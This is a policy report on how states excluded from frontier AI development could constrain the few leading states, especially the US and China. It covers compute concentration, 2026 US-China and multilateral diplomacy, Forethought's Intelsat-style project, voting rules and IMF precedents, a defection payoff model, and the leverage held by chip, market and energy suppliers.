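# How to constrain a small group of states that control frontier AI

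## Which states lead in AI and what has been proposed to limit them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. A handful of companies build them, most of them American or Chinese. Several researchers have proposed making this concentration a rule, under which a few states would develop frontier AI and all the others would agree not to. The motive is mostly safety, since a small number of developers is easier to monitor and has less reason to cut corners in a race. But the rule would also give those few states a lot of power over the others, so its designers also have to consider limits on the group, such as votes for outsiders, shared control of the machines or a duty to pay out part of the profits. In this report, the *leading states* are the few that are allowed to develop frontier AI, or are simply able to, and the *excluded states* are those that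 are not allowed to, whether or not they have signed anything.

### Why so few states can control it

"Compute" means both the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models and the amount of calculation those machines do. That amount is measured in FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2 and 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times more, to train GPT-4. He thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. A training run on that scale would need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, about 5 gigawatts of power (the demand of a city of a million people) and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. Almost no company and only a minority of states could pay for that alone.

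The AI supply chain is also concentrated. Belfield points out that many of its steps have just one to three companies in the world. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government with authority over one of these AI suppliers can refuse export licences, as the US does with China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026 was the second-tier H200. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules again, extending them to data centres in third countries where Chinese customers rent computing power.

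Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing them through training is enormously expensive, but the result is a file, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model without training it. Control over frontier AI therefore depends on who has the compute and who has copies of the weights. A state with neither can use frontier AI only through a connection to someone else's data centre, and the owner can cut that connection.

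The US has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), a summary of an Oxford report. All other states share the remaining 5%, roughly. The figures date from November 2025 and the exact split will have changed since, but the US lead of five to one over China and fifteen to one over the EU is unlikely to have closed in a year.

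AI researchers are much less concentrated in a few countries than computing power is. The Oxford report, *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the US and China. That figure slightly overstates the rest of the world's share, because it includes people who grew up elsewhere and now work in the US. Still, it suggests that most states lack compute rather than talent, which is one reason the report's plan for mid-sized states to build a rival project starts with pooling data centres.

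Uppsala University (2026) describes two options for a state without frontier AI of its own. It can adopt foreign systems and accept that whoever controls them may restrict the service or hold back the best capabilities, or it can use less AI and risk falling behind permanently in its economy and defence. Europe briefly experienced the first problem in 2026, when the US government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic that can find and help fix weaknesses in software. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* treats the episode as confirmation of Europe's worries about dependence. The brief suspension is weak evidence of what the US would do in a serious dispute with an ally, but decent evidence that it can deprive European governments of these capabilities, since none had a model of the same class to switch to.

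### The diplomatic situation in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty reserves frontier AI for any group of states. The two leading states have started talking to each other, and a growing number of other states are asking for an international institution.

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the US had held their first dialogue on AI during their latest round of economic talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A day later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to AI) and a channel through which each government could alert the other to serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording, which differs on whether the next exchange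 will take place "by" November (the American text) or "in" November (the Chinese text).

It is unclear whether that exchange took place. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. In the Chinese account (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), Xi asked for coordination on AI's security risks and Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation. Neither that account nor the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne mentions a session of the dialogue. Bessent did return with an agreement that humans should always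 take part in military decisions that use AI. The two presidents can next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel also lacks detail so far. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Even if the channel worked perfectly, it would carry warnings only between two leading states, because neither government's announcement gives a third state access to it.

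The excluded states' main initiative so far is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. It carried the names of the president of the European Commission and of leaders or foreign ministers from 20 states, including Germany, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 states. The US and China had not joined.

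The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also say UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

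That is a fairly modest request. An institution may be able to convene states without being able to stop a training run, and the call does not specify who would vote in the institution, who would pay for it or whether its inspectors could enter an American or Chinese data centre. The vagueness probably helped to collect signatures, and it allows a government to support the call without taking a position on these hard questions.

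A second group effort followed on 9 November in Paris, where governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) describes a shared responsibility for building AI that is safe and "widely available to all". Ten days later, at the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the US opposed global AI rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). For now, any institution of the kind Finland and Norway have in mind would have to start without the US, which holds three quarters of the compute.

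### Proposals for a closed group

Researchers have proposed going much further than governments have. An early proposal, from 2023, called for a Multinational AGI Consortium that would have been the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can do.) Its members would have enforced a global moratorium on all other advanced AI development, left narrow AI systems alone, and shared the benefits fairly among the signatories. The proposal did not address whether states would agree to this or work out detailed rules for enforcing the ban. It is now mainly of historical interest, as a clear statement of the idea in its purest form.

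Belfield gets to a similar place by steps. He describes four institutions, each of which leans on the one before:

- National rules apply to any training run above a compute threshold, for which he takes 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies would notify their government of such a run, protect the weights, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Later they might need approval in advance.
- An International AI Agency, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), checks that national rules meet a common standard. It would also have the job of promoting research, access and the sharing of benefits.
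- A Secure Chips Agreement, on the model of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, denies advanced chips to any state without a certified set of rules. It would begin with a registry that gives every top-end chip its own number.
- A partnership between the US, its allies and private companies carries out the frontier training runs. It starts as a pilot, grows, absorbs the remaining projects and only at the end looks for agreements with adversaries.

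Under the first three, a state that meets the standard can still import chips and, at least in principle, develop frontier AI. Only the last step closes the group. Belfield acknowledges that all four assume progress will keep depending on huge amounts of compute. He expects the case for these institutions to weaken a lot if better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, made big data centres less necessary. The same applies to any limit on the leading states that works through chips.

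The most concrete plan is "Intelsat for AGI", from *An international project to develop AGI* by the research organisation Forethought. It is named after Intelsat, the body through which the US and other states jointly owned and ran communications satellites from the 1960s on. The note includes a draft treaty in plain English. Nine states would found the project. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the semiconductor supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder but could invest under the name Chinese Taipei. The founders would invite all other countries, including China, to join later.

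The project aims to build AGI that is "safe, secure and beneficial", and the draft defines each of these terms. A safe model, for instance, has been extensively tested for loss of human control and can't help anyone make new biological weapons. A secure model can't be stolen, even by a state's hackers. The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the people who do them now. Members would promise not to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP (about fifty times the training compute of GPT-4) without the project's approval, which would give the project a monopoly on frontier training among its members. To keep their benefits, non-members would have to show that they had respected the same limit.

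Ownership of the project would look like this:

| Holder | Share of equity | Details |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Just under 2% each on average |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Half in equal parts per country, half by population |
| Later buyers | 23% | Sold in stages to states and companies; companies get no votes |

Votes are allocated by equity, so the US could decide any question that needs only a simple majority. Forethought gives the US this much influence because the US is probably essential to such a project and probably wouldn't accept less. Forethought acknowledges that this underrepresents most of the world's population, and that the plan would let the US entrench its dominance in AI. Yet the plan also aims to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It tries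 to reconcile the two with safeguards that don't depend on ordinary votes, such as data-centre kill switches that every founder can access and encrypted model weights split among the founders. Forethought admits in a footnote that the US might not accept the kill switches.

The note's author calls it closer to work in progress than a finished publication, expects many of the details to be wrong, and has grown less sure since writing it that an international project is a good idea. Four of the nine proposed founders (Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and Germany) signed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch, so at least some of the states that such a plan needs are looking for an international arrangement, but it's unclear whether they would accept a share of 2%.

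### What happens to the rivals

All of these plans face the same difficulty, because a rule that stops other states from building frontier AI also removes the rivals that could restrain the states that do build it.

In an open market, a supplier that charges too much or cuts off a customer for political reasons gives that customer a motive to switch suppliers or build an alternative. Forethought gives the example of Airbus, which France, Germany, Spain and the UK set up partly because they didn't want the US to have a monopoly on jet airliners, and which now has most of the market. Competition was enough to constrain Boeing without a charter or a supervisory board, or at least helped a great deal. Under a closed arrangement for AI, a similar European project would need permission from the group whose monopoly it was meant to break.

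Better enforcement of the ban increases the leading states' power over the excluded ones. If inspectors can find every secret training run and exporters withhold chips from every state that breaks the rules, the excluded states can no longer catch up quickly when the leading states abuse their position. A state that left the arrangement in protest would start with few chips, no model weights and no legal way to buy either, while the models inside the group kept improving.

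Rivalry within the group may replace some of what the ban takes away. If the US and China were both leading states, each would have reasons to watch the other and to object if it gained too much. But they would also share an interest in keeping everyone else out, so an excluded state couldn't count on either to take its side. A group with one dominant member lacks even this rivalry. Under the Forethought plan, a country that falls out of good standing loses all AI-related trade with the members, but enforcing the treaty against the US would take two thirds of the votes, and the US holds 52%.

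## How to judge whether a rule can bind a powerful state

If a closed arrangement removes the leading states' outside rivals, only their rivalry with each other and the arrangement's rules can still restrain them. A rule is a *binding* check if it can stop a leading state from breaking it, or make the state lose more than it gains by doing so. It is a *cosmetic* check if it gives other states a role, such as a seat or a vote, but leaves the leading states free to act as they would have without it.

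The wording of a treaty rarely settles which kind a check is. That depends on who controls the machines, who is watching and who can afford to object. Five questions help to find out:

1. Can the leading state act without anyone's consent? A state that needs part of a cryptographic key from someone else can't act alone. A state that has only promised to hold a vote first can.
2. Would others see a breach, and how soon? A lead in AI can grow for as long as nobody reacts.
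3. Who can respond, and do they lose by responding? States seldom carry out a threat that would hurt them more than the breach did.
4. What does leaving cost, and how long does it take? A state that can leave cheaply has to follow the rules only for as long as it likes.
5. Does the check still work if the leading states act together? Many checks rely on one leading state to report or block another.

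If a leading state physically can't act alone, it matters less whether anyone would punish it. If it can act alone, punishment works only if someone notices the breach, someone is willing to respond, and the state can't escape the response by leaving.

### The questions applied to one clause

Suppose a treaty provides that "no leading state shall cut off another member's access to its frontier AI models unless two thirds of the governing board agree." The board has 30 seats, the two leading states hold one each, and any member can withdraw with a year's notice. On paper, the other members are very safe, because any 11 of them could block a cut-off.

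In practice, the leading state can cut off foreign access to frontier models without other states' consent, because its government can order the companies that run them to close foreign accounts.

A state would notice within minutes if its access to frontier AI were cut off completely. A partial cut-off, in which the service gets slower or a weaker model answers the difficult requests, would be much harder to detect. Proving it could take months of testing, and the leading state could always blame a shortage of chips.

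The state that lost access has the strongest reason to retaliate but probably the least ability to do so. Other states outside the controlling group still have access and would risk losing it by joining in. The second leading state could remedy the loss by offering its own models, but it would set the terms.

Withdrawing is also much easier for a leading state than for an excluded one. A leading state keeps its data centres and model weights, and after a year it no longer has to give anyone access, while an excluded state that withdraws in protest over its access loses its claim to that access.

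If the two leading states acted together, the 11 blocking votes would still count, but the victim would have no other supplier. The leading states could even leave together and offer everyone a new treaty without the clause. Something similar happened when the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced GATT, the older tariff agreement. Some GATT members disliked the new commitments. According to an account quoted in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), the major players agreed to withdraw from GATT and sign a new treaty, so everyone who wanted to keep the old benefits in trade with them had to sign too. Some members complained of coercion but then gave in.

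So the clause would do little to stop a determined leading state. It has some value, since it makes a cut-off an undeniable breach and gives cautious officials an argument against it. A different version could do more with the same vote. For example, if the leading state had to keep a large deposit abroad, and the board could pay it to the victim without the leading state's signature, a cut-off would at least cost that state money.

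### What voting rules leave open

Designers of international institutions spend much of their effort on voting rules. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) describes the central difficulty as a trade-off between *decision costs*, the time and bargaining it takes to get enough states to agree, and *exploitation costs*, what states lose when others outvote them. Requiring a larger share of votes raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs. On a board of 30, a simple majority lets 16 states impose a decision on the other 14. Requiring unanimity prevents this, but it lets any one state block a decision the other 29 support.

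Posner and Sykes consider all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, and they blame the intellectual difficulty of designing a system that is both efficient and fair more than great powers or the weakness of international law. That diagnosis looks incomplete for frontier AI, because the trade-off between efficiency and fairness holds only if the losing side complies. If a leading state can ignore a decision it voted against but an excluded state cannot, only the excluded states face exploitation costs, whatever the voting threshold. The UN General Assembly gives every state one vote. Powerful states expected to lose many of those votes and, as Forethought notes, made sure that its resolutions would not be binding.

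Whether a rule can bind a powerful state also depends on what happens when the board can't agree. Suppose 11 of the 30 members side against the rest. If a training run needs approval by two thirds, those 11 can block it. If the board needs two thirds to forbid a run, the same 11 can let it proceed. A high threshold favors whichever side benefits from deadlock, so a rule meant to restrain the leading states should require approval before they act. Even then, the rule has force only if they can't go ahead without that approval.

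### Why powerful states accept limits

Powerful states sign treaties that limit them. In *Controlling Institutions*, a 2011 book on the International Monetary Fund, the World Trade Organization and the European Union, the political scientist Randall Stone argues that these states can accept formal limits because they expect to override them informally when the stakes are high. A state with good alternatives to cooperation can't credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly hurt it, since everyone knows it could walk away.

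Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, distinguishes three kinds of power:

- Structural power comes from attractive options outside the organisation, if using them would hurt the other members.
- Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats.
- Informal power is the ability to get results outside the normal channels, for example by lobbying the head of the organisation.

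Together these allow an unwritten bargain. In ordinary times, weaker states get more formal control than their resources would earn. In return, they let the strongest state take over temporarily when it cares intensely about something. The bargain has a limit, because if the strongest state overrides the rules too often, membership becomes worthless to the others and it loses a useful organisation.

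Stone's main case is the IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble in return for policy reforms. The US holds about 17% of the votes, but Stone (2008) explains in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* how it can still get the terms it wants. The managing director brings each loan to the Executive Board as a finished package, which the board can't amend and almost always approves unanimously. Anyone who wants to change the terms has to do so earlier, while the staff are negotiating, and the directors don't see the confidential documents from that stage. The US also has informal ways to influence the terms. Its director routinely interviewed the heads of IMF missions to Latin America, and senior Treasury officials were closely involved in the negotiations with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and Korea. An AI institution could easily end up working the same way, with a board of many states approving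 what American officials and a few companies had worked out beforehand.

Yet Stone's own data are good evidence that institutions also bind in ordinary cases. He studied the loan conditions of 96 countries between 1992 and 2002, sorted into 19 categories that range from budget deficits to bank reform. In an average month, a borrower faced tests in six of them. Stone used American foreign aid to measure how much a borrower mattered to the US. Aid went with fewer conditions only when the borrower was also financially vulnerable and so had a reason to ask for a favour. For a vulnerable country with a capable government, one standard deviation more aid cut the number of categories by a third. If the US simply ran the Fund, its favourites should have had easier terms all the time. Countries without American aid got roughly the same terms whether they were vulnerable or not, so the staff weren't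 exploiting desperate borrowers either.

Enforcement follows a similar pattern. In *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, Stone (2004) used monthly data on 53 countries from 1990 to 2000 and found that the IMF suspended loan programmes for shorter periods when borrowers had influential patrons.

*Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?* (Copelovitch and Powers 2021) questions whether the US dominates the Fund as much as earlier research suggests. Many studies measure a country's closeness to the US by its votes in the UN General Assembly. Between 1981 and 2017, that measure barely correlated with the size of IMF loans (−0.07). Two other measures, shared treaties and shared memberships in international organisations, gave mixed evidence of American influence, and in some cases countries further from the US did better. Average closeness to five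 major shareholders often explained the outcomes as well as closeness to the US alone did.

This is less of a problem for Stone's 2008 results than for many others, because they rest on the aid measure, and UN voting had no clear effect in his analysis either. But if Copelovitch and Powers are right, the IMF bends its rules mainly when its leading members want the same thing, and that is the situation an excluded state would have most reason to fear.

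The evidence from the IMF is only partly reassuring about AI. Most of an AI institution's work would probably be routine, such as setting test standards or handling requests for access, and fair rules for that work are worth having. But a leading state would care intensely about the cases that excluded states fear most, such as a cut-off during a war or a sudden attempt to gain a decisive lead. It may also have less reason to hold back than the US has at the IMF. The US will want to use the Fund again, so it has to worry that borrowers will abandon it if the US meddles too often. A state that broke an AI agreement once and gained a decisive lead might never need the institution again.

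Courts may resist informal pressure better than executives do. Stone argues that judges have to justify their rulings in legal terms, which makes quiet manipulation harder, and he gives the WTO's dispute system as an example. But this doesn't protect against open defiance. The Loop's *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance* describes the WTO as deadlocked among its powerful members and apparently helpless to stop the current American trade wars.

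Weaker states have often relied on a right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, found exit clauses in 41% of organisations that decide unanimously, 57% of those with one vote per state and majority rule, and 77% of those with weighted votes. They think exit clauses substitute for a veto. When states were designing the IMF in 1944, an adviser to the US State Department argued that small nations' freedom to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the large ones. This works only if the large states would lose something they value when small states left. Large states can also threaten to leave, and Daßler and colleagues observe that declining powers now use exits and vetoes to extort concessions. They suggest special exit penalties for powerful members, which would make leaving harder for the states that find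 it easiest.

### When breaking the agreement pays

A simple model can quantify a leading state's incentive to break an agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025) include one in an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on chips with built-in devices that verify or limit their use. In the model, two powers have agreed to restrain their AI development, and each can keep the agreement or secretly break it. Once one side discovers a breach, it drops the agreement too, and both race without limits.

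Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, which stands for the present balance of power. Winning the race is worth *W*. Losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI or a war between the two. Let *d* be the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *p* the chance that the side that broke the agreement first wins if it doesn't. Breaking the agreement is then worth

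*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p*

and a rational state keeps its word as long as this is less than 1.

Suppose the prize is worth 1.5 times the present balance and the chance of winning it is 75%. With no risk of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, slightly more than the 1 from keeping it. That value falls below 1 if the risk of catastrophe, *d*, exceeds 1 − 1/1.125, or about 11%. This is consistent with the appendix's example, in which Aarne and Petrie find that with the same prize and a 10% risk, the agreement is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. At 75%, with that 10% risk, the payoff is 1.0125, so breaking the agreement is barely worth it.

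The result changes a lot with the inputs. The table gives the risk of catastrophe above which breaking the agreement stops paying:

| Chance that the first defector wins | Prize worth 1.5 | Prize worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never pays | 33% |
| 75% | 11% | 56% |
| 90% | 26% | 63% |
| 100% | 33% | 67% |

The last row follows from 1 − 1/*W*. Above that risk, even a state that is certain to win the race should stay out of it. (The appendix prints the limit as 1/*W*, which doesn't follow from its own inequality. For a prize worth 3, the misprint would make the agreement look safe at a risk of 33% when the correct figure is 67%.)

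Aarne and Petrie set the prize at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount might put it at 2 to 10, and a state content with its position might put it near 1, so a prize of 3 isn't extreme. For the risk of catastrophe, they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume the risk would be higher without coordination and use 10%. But a government will decide based on the risk it believes in, and a government that thinks it is winning may well believe the risk is low.

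Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would rather lose to other people than have AI destroy everyone. Treating the two outcomes as equally bad makes the agreement look more stable than it is. If losing were worth 0.5, the first defector's expected value if no catastrophe occurred would be 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.25, and the risk of catastrophe needed to deter defection would rise from 11% to 20%.

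Quick detection helps because it lowers *p*. Between equal powers, a breach that the other side discovers immediately gives almost no head start, so the chance of winning stays near 50%. If one state finds a way around devices that block breaches outright, its lead could be larger than under an agreement that relied on inspection alone, because its rival's chips are still restricted.

A state that starts well ahead may have a high chance of winning even if the other side reacts at once. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could then offer concessions that make the agreement more valuable to the leader. In the example with a 75% chance of winning, raising that value from 1 to 1.13 would remove the temptation even if there were no risk of catastrophe.

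All of this concerns the leading states' restraint towards each other. Excluded states also benefit, since a catastrophe would hit them too, but the model has no third player, so we can learn little from it about how the leading states would treat one. Suppose a leading state doubles the price of AI services for an excluded state, or cuts it off. The other leading state has lost nothing and has no reason to start a race, so the risk of catastrophe doesn't change. The first state keeps its payoff of 1 and adds whatever it gained. The concessions could even harm excluded states, if one leading state secured the other's cooperation by leaving it a region's markets to exploit.

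To deter this kind of treatment, the chance of retaliation multiplied by the loss it would cause the leading state has to exceed that state's gain. If overcharging is worth 0.05 to the leading state and retaliation would cause it a loss of 0.2, the chance of retaliation has to be above one in four. If the excluded states can only cause a loss of 0.04, even certain retaliation isn't enough.

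## What excluded states can offer, withhold or threaten

How much a leading state would lose by breaking a rule depends on what other states can do to it. Some make things it needs, such as chipmaking machines. Others have a large market, spare electricity or good researchers, and a few might be able to build frontier AI together. Governments have hardly ever tried to use these advantages against the US, so the times in this table are rough guesses.

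| Source of leverage | Main holders | Time until it hurts | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip equipment and materials | Netherlands, Japan | Months to years | Until the leading state has substitutes |
| Finished chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Weeks to months | Until factories elsewhere replace them |
| Market access | EU, Japan, India | Months | While AI companies need foreign revenue |
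| Talent | Europe, Canada, India and others | Years | Until AI does most AI research |
| Energy and sites | Gulf states and other hosts | Hours, once a data centre is running | While the owner depends on that site |
| Legitimacy | Large groups of states | Days, but weakly | While the leading states compete for followers |
| A rival project | Mid-sized AI powers together | Years | While it keeps up with the frontier |

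### Chips and the machines that make them

Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make most of the chips that train frontier AI. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with those chips, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals used in chipmaking.

Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* doubts, with good reason, that Europe can turn this monopoly into bargaining power. Most American AI chips come from Taiwanese factories, so to hurt the US, the Netherlands would have to stop deliveries to Taiwan, where the machines already installed would keep working for some time. ASML also makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could easily retaliate. Taiwan could hurt the US sooner by holding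 back finished chips. But it relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops.

Even a complete stop in the supply of new chips to the US would change the balance of power slowly, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running. If China's compute doubled every year and the US got no new chips, China would need about 2.3 years (log₂ 5) to close the fivefold gap of late 2025. American companies would suffer much sooner, because they would have to turn customers away.

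This leverage won't last forever either. China makes small amounts of near-frontier chips without EUV machines by using an older type of ASML machine at higher cost, according to American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck* concludes that sustained investment can bypass the bottleneck. The US would probably find this easier than China has, because it has large equipment makers of its own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar point about America's own leverage, calling it outdated to see US chips as a permanent chokepoint.

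The US, by contrast, can cut off AI models overnight. Its order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the US. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't easily sort the users of a shared service by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, three days after launching Fable 5. The government was worried about a method of bypassing the model's safeguards, not about a dispute with its allies, but the order applied equally to Canada, France, Germany, the UK, Japan and Italy, according to *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026).

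DW reports that the US government lifted the restrictions only after Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to it. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change. None of these terms entitles foreign customers to a warning if that happens.

### Markets, researchers, sites and approval

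A state that closes its market to American AI hurts its own companies first, so the threat is credible only if they have a substitute. Cheap Chinese models increasingly provide one. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers choose between models, American models' share of traffic fell from about 70% to about 30% in the year to September 2026 (García Herrero, 2026, *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*). DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a Chinese model, cost $0.14 for an amount of input text that cost $5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

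American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market, but they need the revenue. The largest data-centre companies issued more than $350 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that debt would be harder to justify if they lost their European customers. The US could respond to European customers leaving with tariffs. Customers who switched from American to Chinese models would also still depend on a leading state, so the threat to switch would be empty if the US and China agreed on their terms.

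Talent is harder for a government to withhold, because it can't easily enforce a ban on its citizens doing research in San Francisco, and the US could offer them citizenship and better pay. A well-funded project at home would probably attract more people than a ban would bring back, but it would take years to build, and human researchers matter less as AI does more of the research.

Energy and sites have become more valuable because Americans increasingly object to data centres. García Herrero cites a poll in which roughly two thirds opposed building them, and reports that local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A country with land and power can host data centres instead, as the United Arab Emirates is doing for Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure programme. A host can cut the electricity within hours, and each new data centre increases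 its leverage. But an American owner who fears a shutdown will keep the most important training runs at home, and the US can stop sending chips. Hosts have less to offer China, which is adding generating capacity much faster than the US.

Approval is the one thing that almost every state can withhold. The Paris pledge of 9 November shows that a group of mostly mid-sized states can use it to get a promise from American companies, even when the US government hasn't joined. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, without the US or China, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers committed to mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use. The pledge attached no penalty, though, so any company can abandon its promise if it becomes inconvenient.

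The leading states care about other states' approval while they compete for followers. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes the United States and China as increasingly looking for AI partners in Southeast Asia, and in July China founded a World AI Cooperation Organization aimed at developing countries. A state that both are courting can ask for something in return. If the two leading states divided up the world or stopped competing, its approval would give it much less leverage.

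### A rival project

The Oxford blueprint proposes that mid-sized states build frontier AI together. It calls them "bridge powers", meaning states with real AI capabilities that are too small to stay at the frontier alone, and leaves it to the founders to decide who belongs. They would share a few core facilities, contribute money, chips, data or people, and license the resulting models. The blueprint claims that such a partnership could feasibly produce frontier models and gives these projected costs:

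| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projections extrapolate past cost growth, by a factor of 2.4 a year for training runs and 1.9 for clusters, and the blueprint warns in its notes that they should be treated with caution. They may well be too low, since the chief executive of Anthropic expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. A competitive developer must also pay for several runs a year, plus experiments and salaries.

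By late 2025 the EU had committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, roughly the price of one leading cluster in 2028. It planned to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips. If each chip equalled an Nvidia H100, that would be almost half of the 1.08 million that the research group Epoch AI counted in the US in October 2025, but the US total has grown since. The blueprint relies on cleverer spending to make up the difference. It cites DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier for less money, and suggests concentrating on reliable models for industries where mistakes are unacceptable. It adds that the project could influence negotiations without taking the lead.

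The most serious objection to the blueprint is that it assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it from American companies, as one of its own notes says. The US could therefore cut off the project's supply of chips. *Challenges to Chokepoints* argues that states which develop AI domestically replace one dependence with another, on foreign hardware and maintenance, and that their models will lag behind the leading American and Chinese ones. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* adds that complete self-sufficiency may make a country more resilient but limits how much influence it can gain over others.

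These objections matter less if the project is mainly a bargaining tool. A closed arrangement would forbid it, so the leading states might compensate the others for giving it up. But they'd do so only if they thought the project could succeed. It would look much more credible if the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined, because the US couldn't then cut off the project's chip supply without risking its own.

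### Why the US might accept limits

Forethought offers several reasons why the US would join a shared project when it could go ahead alone. The project would spread the costs. It would attract foreign researchers who might not want to help the US dominate everyone else, and Americans who have doubts about working for their government. It would secure the supply of chips. Members could put the US first in line for them, persuade ASML and TSMC to expand, and refuse to supply countries such as China and Russia. The project would also add checks on any person or institution that tried to take too much power.

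Forethought also lists threats that other states could make:

- Chip-producing states could withhold chips or equipment from the US, or supply China instead.
- Governments could close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it.
- They could start their own AGI programme, then threaten to cut corners on safety or sell the model weights to China.
- They could buy up chips and release them only for a joint project.
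- Some could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war.

Forethought admits that many of these threats are "far outside the current realm of likelihood". It expects them to become more likely if governments come to believe that AGI is close, because they would then fear losing all their power to whoever built it first. But American leaders who believed this would also accept much more harm to stay in control, so the threats would be less effective. Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something on the scale of electricity or the internet, in which case cost-sharing would matter more and extreme threats less.

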